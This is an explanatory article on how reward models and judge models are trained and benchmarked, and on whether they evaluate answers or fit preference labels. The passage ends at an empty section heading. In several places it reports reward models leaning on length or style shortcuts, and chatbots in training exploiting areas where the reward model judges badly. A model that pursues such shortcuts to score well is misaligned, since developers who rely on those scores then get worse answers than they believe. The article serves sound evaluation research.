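# Do reward models and judge models evaluate answers, or fit preference labels?

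## How does a language model become a reward model or a judge?

Reward models and judge models are language models that score or compare answers, usually ones written by other language models. AI developers rely on them because much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice, a summary or a story, has no answer key. A reward model stands in for the person who would otherwise have to read and rate every answer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several drafts, and researchers use judge models to mark benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). All these models start as general language models, and most are then trained further on records of which answers people preferred. Their accuracy could come mainly from the general model or from those records. The difference matters because the records cover only some kinds of question and reflect only some people's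 tastes.

### Preference pairs

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or an AI model in a person's place, judged better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 65,000 pairs by showing hired labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose one. Labellers can also rank more than two answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked four to nine answers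 per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback is most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". One reason to collect this feedback as comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that two readers who disagree about whether a summary deserves a six or a seven may still agree on which of two summaries is better. Comparisons also fit existing statistical models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

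Preference labels are judgments, often made quickly. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, and such disagreement limits how closely any model can match the labels.

### From a language model to a single score

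A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden vector, and its last layer (the unembedding layer) turns that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores determine which token comes next. To make a scalar reward model, developers take the last layer off and put a linear head in its place, which turns the hidden vector into one number:

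$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *h* the hidden vector at the final token, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. *CRISP* (2026) builds reward models for cultural propriety this way from two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The head starts with random weights, and training adjusts both the head and the whole model beneath it over two passes through the pairs. The head has one weight for each entry of the hidden vector, so a few thousand at most in models of this size. Reward models start from a base language model because it supplies everything else. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes language models as having the necessary semantic understanding built in.

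Base models differ in how much training they have already had. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model pretrained to predict the next token of a large body of text, then fine-tuned it on examples of good answers that people had written. They attached the head after this fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did the same.

Training needs a link between scores and labels, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

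$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

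Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, which gives the labeller's choice a predicted probability of about 0.69 and a loss of about 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training corrects the scores more strongly when the prediction is more wrong, so it pushes them apart with a strength of 0.31 in the first case and the opposite way with a strength of 0.69 in the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

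The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift all their scores after training to make answers written by their labellers average zero. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and a higher one means only that the raters who produced the data would be more likely to prefer that answer. Scores can predict those preferences very well. Bai and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with crowdworkers' real choices and found a close match for a model trained only on helpfulness data, though the model was slightly underconfident when they mixed in data on harmful requests.

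### What the loss picks up

The loss has no term for quality. Suppose labellers chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a reward model can detect only which answer is longer. If the model ignores length, it gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and the average loss is 0.693. If it adds a bonus of 0.405 to the longer answer's reward, it gives that answer a probability of 0.6, and the average loss falls to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Training therefore converges on this bonus. The result is the same whether the longer answers were more complete or the labellers took length as a sign of effort, and whether there are ten thousand pairs or ten million.

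Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give a general version of this argument. They derive it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answer-writing model itself on preference pairs, without a separate reward model but with a loss of the same form. They divide the differences between chosen and rejected answers into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious ones. The score gap is a weighted sum of both, so giving weight to a spurious feature can lower the loss in two cases. Chosen answers may have more of the feature on average than rejected ones, or the feature may be correlated with a core feature and so help predict the preference. Both are properties of the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not help. The derivation assumes a simplified model with fixed features. The toy case also had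 no feature competing with length. A base model that could detect completeness directly would normally put less weight on length, though this analysis suggests it might still put some.

A feature that predicts labels without making an answer better is a shortcut. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry training has trouble capturing whether a mathematical solution is correct, which requires checking, and relies instead on how detailed the solution looks. Bai and colleagues give a similar example, in which the question was how a US presidential election works. One reply was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the fluent one much higher. Researchers had written that reply by hand, whereas the training pairs contained only model-written text, so it may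 have been unfamiliar to the models as well as misleading. Still, in the same evaluation, the largest model picked the better answer in 86% of its comparisons, against a reported human average of 75%, which is a reason not to dismiss these models.

The way a reward model computes its score also affects what it learns, even when the labels and base model are the same. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the original. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with one computed by a linear head, using the same data, loss and language model for both. The implicit reward depended more on the particular tokens in an answer and often generalised worse.

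### Judges and reward models that write

A language model can also give its verdict in words. In the simplest arrangement, a prompted judge, a general model receives the question, two answers and an instruction to say which is better, with no training for the task. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set this up in two ways with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdict tokens. In the other, the model wrote out its reasoning, a chain of thought, before giving the verdict. Instruction-tuned models like this one have usually already been trained on preferences, and Mahan and colleagues note that the Llama 3 family went through DPO and also used separate reward models.

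A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on written judgments. *mR3* (2025), a multilingual judge, learned from 100,000 of them with the ordinary next-token loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each successive word of the reference judgment, in both the reasoning and the verdict. What such a judge learns therefore depends on who or what wrote the judgments.

Generative reward models also write their verdicts, but their training relies on preference labels. In the simplest version Mahan and colleagues tried, the model learned to output only the token for the winning answer. In another, the model wrote reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and was trained on the attempts whose verdict matched the label. A further version also used the failed attempts, training the model to prefer reasoning that led to the labelled verdict over reasoning that did not. *Enhancing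 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists several more recent systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Filtering by the label can let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the labelled verdict, so a written argument doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict by that argument.

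Scalar reward models are mainly used in training. Stiennon and colleagues treated the score as the reward for a whole summary and used reinforcement learning to raise it. They penalised the model for drifting too far from the original, because pushing a score too high can make the answers worse (overoptimisation). Reward models also choose among finished answers. Bai and colleagues typically generated 16 replies and used a reward model to select among them. Prompted and fine-tuned judges do most of the marking on benchmarks of open-ended answers. Generative reward models can do any of these jobs, but they take time to write their output, and Liu and colleagues list this delay among their main practical drawbacks.

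### Two explanations of their accuracy

One explanation, elicitation, is that the base model already represents what makes an answer good, and training on preference labels only gets it to output this as a score or a verdict. The rival explanation, fitting, is that the labels train the model on the regularities of one dataset, including its labellers' habits, the style of the models that wrote its answers, and anything else that happened to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

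Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described both possibilities in similar terms and tested them. They fine-tuned pretrained-only models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by a much weaker model. The strong model should avoid its teacher's mistakes if fine-tuning only draws out abilities it already has, but copy them if it learns to fit the labels. They took the gap in performance between the weak teacher and the same strong model trained on true labels, and measured what share of it the strong model recovered when trained on the weak labels. In a made-up example, if the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 70% with true labels, scoring 61% with weak labels would recover a tenth of the gap.

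On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about a tenth. When the student was far stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on that data often rose at first, then fell before the end of a single pass as it learned the teacher's errors. That looks like fitting, but larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which we would not expect from fitting alone. The "true" labels for reward modelling were themselves human preferences, and they may partly reflect the taste of a particular group of labellers, which a model could not infer from general understanding.

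A later result points more clearly towards elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, trained Llama 3 base models using only labels that the models had generated themselves. On a reward-modelling task built from the Alpaca dataset, the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as when trained on the dataset's best labels, and better than when trained on crowdsourced ones. On this one dataset, outside labels seem to have added very little.

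Elicitation and fitting are the ends of a range, and a single model can involve both. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear head on a frozen model of text and images, so the head can use only features from the base model, and the comparisons determine how much weight each feature gets. A base model can represent length, among other things, so a reward model could detect only what its base model already represents and still reward the wrong things because of its labels.

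The two explanations do make different predictions:

| | If labels mainly elicit | If labels mainly teach one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A stronger base gives a better reward model from the same labels, and a prompted judge comes close to a trained one | Different bases end up close together after training on the same labels; changing the dataset matters more |
| Number of labels | A few are enough, and their source matters little | Accuracy keeps rising, but mostly on pairs from the same source |
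| Reasoning before the verdict | Helps where an answer needs working out | Adds little, because surface features have already settled the verdict |
| Unfamiliar data | Accuracy holds wherever the base model is competent | Accuracy falls, and drops below chance where a shortcut favours the worse answer |

Few single results will decide between the columns. A stronger base model may also learn a dataset's quirks faster, so a gain from a better base model is only partial evidence for elicitation. Tests also vary in how "unfamiliar" they are. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, against 72.4% on the labellers the models had trained on. The models had therefore learned something more general than a few individuals' preferences, but the new labellers were judging the same kinds of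 answer for the same project, and the test could not detect a habit that all five groups shared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that when the same workforce labels the training and test data, success shows that the model has fitted the labellers' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what people care about.

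## Which tests can tell evaluating from fitting labels?

The most obvious test of a reward model is label agreement. Developers hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. Even a perfect evaluator would get less than 100%, because some labels are wrong.

### The limit set by noisy labels

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better. The label picks it out with probability *q*, and a judge picks it out with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

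$$P(\text{agree}) = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With *q* = 0.75, a perfect evaluator agrees with 75% of the labels and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with 70%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy produces only a five-point difference in agreement. This value of *q* is realistic, because two labellers who were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% in Bai and colleagues' study. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling at 60 to 70% for older test sets such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

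A model can score above the ceiling if it shares some of the labellers' errors. If the wrong labels all came from a habit, such as trusting a confident tone, a model that had learned the habit would make the same mistakes and could score well above 75%. The perfect evaluator would then score lower than the biased model, and adding test pairs from the same labellers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

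Even perfect labels would not be enough to tell evaluating from using a shortcut. Suppose a test has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, and the better answer is the longer one in 700 of them. A program that always picks the longer answer scores 70%. So does a judge that reads the answers and is right 70% of the time regardless of length. On the other 300 pairs, the program scores 0% and the judge still scores 70%. To separate the two, a test needs pairs where the shortcut favours the worse answer or gives no information.

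Something similar happened on real data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel. Judging by its name and results, it seems to prefer the longer answer. Its choices matched 59.8% of human votes, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Where voters had preferred the shorter answer, the baseline matched 6.1% of votes and Nemotron matched 62.7%.

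### From strong against weak to right against wrong

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first widely used public benchmark for reward models, from 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections. In the ordinary chat section, the better answer often comes from a much stronger model, as in the subset that pairs GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. In the harder chat section, some of the worse answers are well written but address a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Safety pairs contrast refusals with harmful answers, and helpful answers with needless refusals. Reasoning pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to maths problems with models' incorrect attempts.

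Many of these pairs leave room for shortcuts. A model could pick the right answer by recognising GPT-4 Turbo's style, or by telling human-written maths from machine-written maths, without following the content. By mid-2024 the best reward model already scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 97.3% on reasoning. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) suspect in *JudgeBench* that high reasoning scores partly reflect contamination, since developers often train reward models on the dataset that the maths pairs come from.

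RewardBench also has a fifth section of older human preference labels, which counts for half as much as the others. Two models with similar scores on most of the other sections differed widely on this one. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, scored through its implicit reward, and a reward model built on Mistral 7B came within three points of each other on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, and Tulu was ten points ahead on hard chat. On the older human labels, the Mistral model scored 74.3% and Tulu 52.8%, barely better than chance. The Mistral model may have been trained on similar labels, or implicit rewards may work poorly on those datasets. Either way, the human labels alone would have made Tulu look nearly useless, despite its scores on the other sections.

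*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate content from style. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most of its 1,327 pairs. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. For example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat might differ only in that the wrong one says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests of the code to pick a right one and a wrong one. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

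Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. The first two rows below are hypothetical, and the other two show real models from 2024.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
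|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores style, right 75% of the time | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Follows style only | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested. It detected most content errors when both answers had the same style, but often chose the wrong answer when style favored it, so the model seems to evaluate content while also relying on style. SOLAR did best on the hard pairs and worst on the easy ones, which suggests that it favors plain answers. A high score on the hard pairs is therefore good evidence of evaluating only when the scores on the easy and same-style pairs are about as high. The averages also combine very different tasks. Skywork's model scored 95.7% on safety, where one answer usually refuses and the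 other doesn't, but only 54.5% on code.

### Pairs with checkable answers

JudgeBench measures how often a judge picks the correct answer, and it uses no preference labels. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so their style should differ little. They also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting, since a judge could otherwise have picked the right answer by its format.

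Each judge sees every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%. JudgeLM-7B, a fine-tuned judge, scored 25.1%, which looks more like guessing than like a preference for wrong answers. Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so the order cannot affect them and guessing would give them 50%. This makes it harder to compare the best reward model's 64.3% with GPT-4o's 56.6% as a prompted judge. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it was judging its own inconsistent answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on this set to 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues made from its own answers.

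Frick and colleagues took a similar approach on a larger scale in one half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Four language models answered questions from five existing test sets, with each model answering each question 32 times. The questions covered general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions, and software could check every answer. The researchers mostly dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, chose the right one 69% of the time, and the length baseline 46%.

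Tests with checkable answers avoid the noise of human labels, but they cover only part of what reward models do. A model that recognises a correct proof may still have learned one group's taste in poems or advice. The questions also come from public test sets, so some base models may have been pretrained on them and their answers. A high score would then reflect memory more than skill at evaluating.

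### Human votes

The other half of PPE contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The answers came from 20 well-known models. A combination of several prompted judges agreed with the votes most often, 68.6% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the judge's accuracy depends on how often the votes identify the better answer. If the judge's errors are independent of the voters', the formula above gives the judge an accuracy of about 87% when the votes are right 75% of the time, and about 96% when they are right 70% of the time. Neither estimate holds if the judge tends to make the same errors as the voters.

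Pooling the votes into a ranking of the 20 models makes them more informative, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs while a consistent bias does not. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest agreement with individual votes of the models tested, at 56.6%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The length baseline agreed with more of the votes, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that agreement on single pairs may matter more for training, which depends on individual answers, while agreement on rankings may matter more for comparing models.

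### New prompts and lower scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, to avoid reusing prompts from earlier benchmarks. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. In the section on precise instructions, each prompt includes a condition, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether each answer meets it. One model wrote all four answers to each of these prompts, so the answers are similar in general quality.

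A section called Ties tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among right answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven right answers. The model should score all of them above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that had learned from its labels to strongly favour "red" over "green" would lose marks, but comparing one right answer with one wrong answer would never reveal that preference.

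The labels on factual questions are less independent. Malik and colleagues kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed around 30% of the candidates. Any mistake those two models share is now in the answer key, and a judge built on a related model may gain credit for repeating it.

Leading models on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Some of that drop would have happened even if the questions were equally easy, because beating three wrong answers is harder than beating one. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three about 73% of the time if the results were independent (0.9 cubed). In practice it would do somewhat better, because an answer that outscores one rival tends to outscore the others. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the earlier scores came from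 familiarity with old prompts.

In Malik and colleagues' results, a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest with 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both used as prompted judges, scored 79.5% and 76.5%. The hardest section was precise instructions, where the best score was 66.3%. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues' highest reported score was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. Researchers were still using RM-Bench and JudgeBench in 2026, for example in *AdaJudge*, which proposes a new kind of reward model. All the scores here are for models from 2025 or earlier, and the best judges of 2026 may do considerably better.

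### Does a high score predict a useful reward model?

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy per reward model to prefer the top-scoring answer to another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot was which. Five of the nine trained copies rated higher than the original, and the other four were indistinguishable from it.

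RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with these ratings. All nine reward models were popular and had done well on RewardBench, so differences between their scores may have meant little. The best predictor was agreement with individual votes in the human half of PPE. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, though with only nine models the plausible range is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any area where the reward model judges badly.

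This experiment cannot distinguish evaluating from fitting labels, because Chatbot Arena supplied both the test and the outcome. A reward model that had learned the voters' habits would score well on the test and also train a chatbot that those voters liked. Frick and colleagues partly addressed this by recalculating the ratings with a statistical correction for style. The ratings' link with human votes became slightly weaker, and their link with correctness accuracy did not change. We would expect this if the votes predicted the ratings partly because of shared tastes in style.

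Liu and colleagues looked for a similar link using four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, and the chatbots other researchers had trained with them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the chatbots' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. With so few reward models, even the higher correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The strongest evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers. Most of the tasks, such as maths, coding and factual questions, had checkable results, so a model could not have done well by learning labellers' habits alone. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, though choosing among finished answers is close to what the benchmark itself measures.

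Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The chatbot started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% raised that average to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with the same preference data. Training with some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which descends from the same pretrained Llama as the chatbot but is a different model. Results were also worse when a reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used to train the chatbot. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use reinforcement learning to apply the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to a model related to their own chatbot, rather than download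 that reward model.

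## What does the base model contribute?

Researchers can measure the base model's contribution by training different base models on the same labels. Developers seem to do this rarely. In December 2024, about half of the 30 highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench used a version of Meta's Llama 3. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained reward models from 40 base models to test whether Llama was a good default.

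### The same labels on 40 base models

All 40 base models were already instruction-tuned and had between 0.5 and 10 billion parameters. The training data came from HelpSteer2, a small open dataset with two kinds of human judgment on the same answers. One version has ratings of each answer on qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and the other records which of two answers people judged better.

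Ahrabian and colleagues trained one set of reward models to predict the ratings, then combined the predicted ratings into a single score, using the weights that best matched held-out preference labels. They trained a second set on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They tuned the learning rate separately for each base model, which makes it less likely that a model did badly because its learning rate was unsuitable. The table gives the RewardBench averages for seven of the 40.

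| Base model (all instruction-tuned) | Parameters (billions) | Trained on ratings | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 10.3 | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.7 | 75.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 67.8 | 55.6 |

Across all 40 models, scores ranged from 53.9 to 88.1 after training on ratings and from 54.5 to 76.1 after training on pairs. Such wide variation among reward models trained on the same labels suggests that the labels don't mainly determine the scores. Errors in RewardBench's answer key don't seem to explain the low scores. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong and had three annotators judge each one. The majority verdict agreed with the key on 98% of them.

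In the headline result, the best base model of similar size beats the Llama default by 3 to 14 percentage points. The 14 comes from comparing Gemma-2-2B with Llama-3.2-1B, which has less than half as many parameters. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are closer in size, at 3.1 and 3.2 billion parameters. Qwen beat Llama by 13.6 points after training on pairs, but by only 3.1 points after training on ratings.

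Larger models usually did better. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores after training on ratings rose from 59.0 with 0.5 billion parameters to 86.5 with 7.6 billion. But Qwen2.5-1.5B beat the older Qwen1.5-7B, which has five times as many parameters. At around 7 billion parameters, the three generations of Qwen scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5. Alibaba pretrained them on about 4, 7 and 18 trillion tokens respectively. It probably improved their instruction tuning as well, so we can't credit the whole gain to pretraining.

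Another problem with treating these differences as differences in general understanding is that many of the 40 chat models had probably already learned from preference labels during their developers' own training. The labels were the same only in the last stage, so a strong base model's results may partly reflect the earlier labels.

The form of the labels mattered about as much as the choice of base model. The 40 reward models averaged 75.6 after training on ratings and 62.6 after training on pairs, a difference of 13 points. With Falcon3-10B the difference was 28 points, so the benefit from what that model had already learned about good answers depended heavily on the training method. Ahrabian and colleagues found Bradley-Terry training less stable and more prone to overfitting. They also note that some base models might perform differently with a larger dataset.

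### Predicting which base model will do well

Training 40 reward models is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues checked whether a base model's existing benchmark results could predict its success as a reward model. They collected results on 33 standard benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding, common sense and reading. Results on many of these benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score.

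ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) had the strongest correlation across the sections of RewardBench. In a language-inference test, a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise describes a woman with a very big grin, it supports the hypothesis that she is happy. People wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool the language models of the time, so matching words between the two texts is usually not enough to find the right answer.

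This skill would plausibly help a judge, because checking a summary against its source and noticing that an answer contradicts itself are both close to language inference. A model also has to read the prompt and the answers closely to do well on RewardBench's hard chat section.

Even so, no single benchmark was good at picking out the best base models. The 40 scores after training on ratings have a standard deviation of about 8 points. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, so predictions based on it would typically be wrong by about 5 points:

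$$8 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 4.8$$

The second-best and tenth-best base models are only 5.5 points apart. Such a benchmark can distinguish good base models from bad ones, but it can't reliably rank the good ones. Ahrabian and colleagues measured this by comparing each benchmark's top models with RewardBench's. ANLI again had more overlap than the other benchmarks, but its overlap was still low at the top of the list.

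Combining benchmarks worked better than using one. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted a formula that could include every benchmark, but it used only five inputs: two coding tests, a test involving toxic language, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters. The formula's lists of the top five to ten models overlapped with RewardBench's by 18% more on average than lists based on the single benchmark with the highest correlation. ANLI was not among the five inputs, perhaps because the other benchmarks already covered what it measured.

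This formula may reflect RewardBench more than judging in general. Ahrabian and colleagues note that its inputs closely match RewardBench's sections. Code makes up 69% of the pairs in the reasoning section, so a model that is good at coding has an advantage there whether or not it would judge essays well. The researchers also fitted the final formula to all 40 models and seem to have measured the overlap on those same models, which would make the formula look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

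They then estimated what each base model had been pretrained on by measuring how much probability it gave to the text of a million documents, including books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. A model usually gives higher probability to text it was trained on. Adding these estimates to the formula reduced its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. That would be a large improvement, but the formula now had ten inputs and was fitted to at most 40 models, so some of it could be overfitting.

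None of these correlations shows that improving a base model's language inference would make it a better judge. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and any benchmark that tracks this general progress will correlate with RewardBench. Testing for a causal effect would require an experiment that improves language inference without changing the model's other abilities.

### Is judging a form of language inference?

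In *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that judging an answer and language inference are basically the same kind of task. Both take two texts and return a score between 0 and 1. Language inference scores a premise and a hypothesis based on logic, while reward modelling scores a prompt and an answer based on what people prefer. They therefore describe language inference as a basic form of reward modelling in which the only preference is for logical truth, and conclude that a language model with better comprehension will make a better judge.

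The shared form only weakly supports this conclusion, because other tasks also take two texts and return a number, such as scoring a search result against a query or a translation against its source. A good answer also often doesn't follow logically from its prompt, as when the prompt asks for a poem.

Ning and colleagues also offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a regression on 800 items from e-SNLI, a language-inference dataset with written explanations. They compared a model's confidence that the premise supported the hypothesis with its confidence in preferring the hypothesis as an answer, and found that one explained 85 to 90% of the variance in the other. However, both measurements used the same items, and for the preference task they asked whether "the answer is correct" and defined "Yes" as the right response whenever the premise supported the hypothesis. A model should have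 similar confidence in its answers to two versions of one question, so the high correlation is very weak evidence about preferences between real answers.

The second test is more informative because it measures judging on separate data. Ning and colleagues compared four judge designs. Two used Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, which predict the next token. The other two used BERT or DeBERTa, older and much smaller models that learned to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. One design in each pair also had a written explanation.

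The paper's own proposal, ESFP-RM, uses BERT or DeBERTa with explanations. A separate language model, OPT, writes one explanation assuming the answer is good and another assuming it is bad. BERT or DeBERTa then reads the prompt and answer with each explanation in turn, and fills in a blank with "Yes" or "No". The score is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes".

| Design | Accuracy on e-SNLI | Average on three sets of preference pairs |
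|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 | 63–66 | 56 |
| Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, with explanation | 72–78 | 57–58 |
| BERT or DeBERTa | 52–60 | 51–55 |
| ESFP-RM | 90–92 | 60–61 |

The designs rank in the same order on both measures, as the claim predicts. The link is weak in practical terms, though, because the best design leads the next-best by 12 to 20 points on language inference but by only about 3 points in judging. It is unclear how much of ESFP-RM's comprehension comes from BERT or DeBERTa. In the paper's example of the woman with the grin, the explanation is that "a grin suggests happiness", which nearly gives the answer.

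Language inference is probably one of the skills a judge needs. Ahrabian and colleagues' correlations and this comparison are both consistent with that, but neither shows that it is the main skill. Language inference also seems unlikely to settle which of two accurate answers people would rather read.

### What training before the preference labels adds

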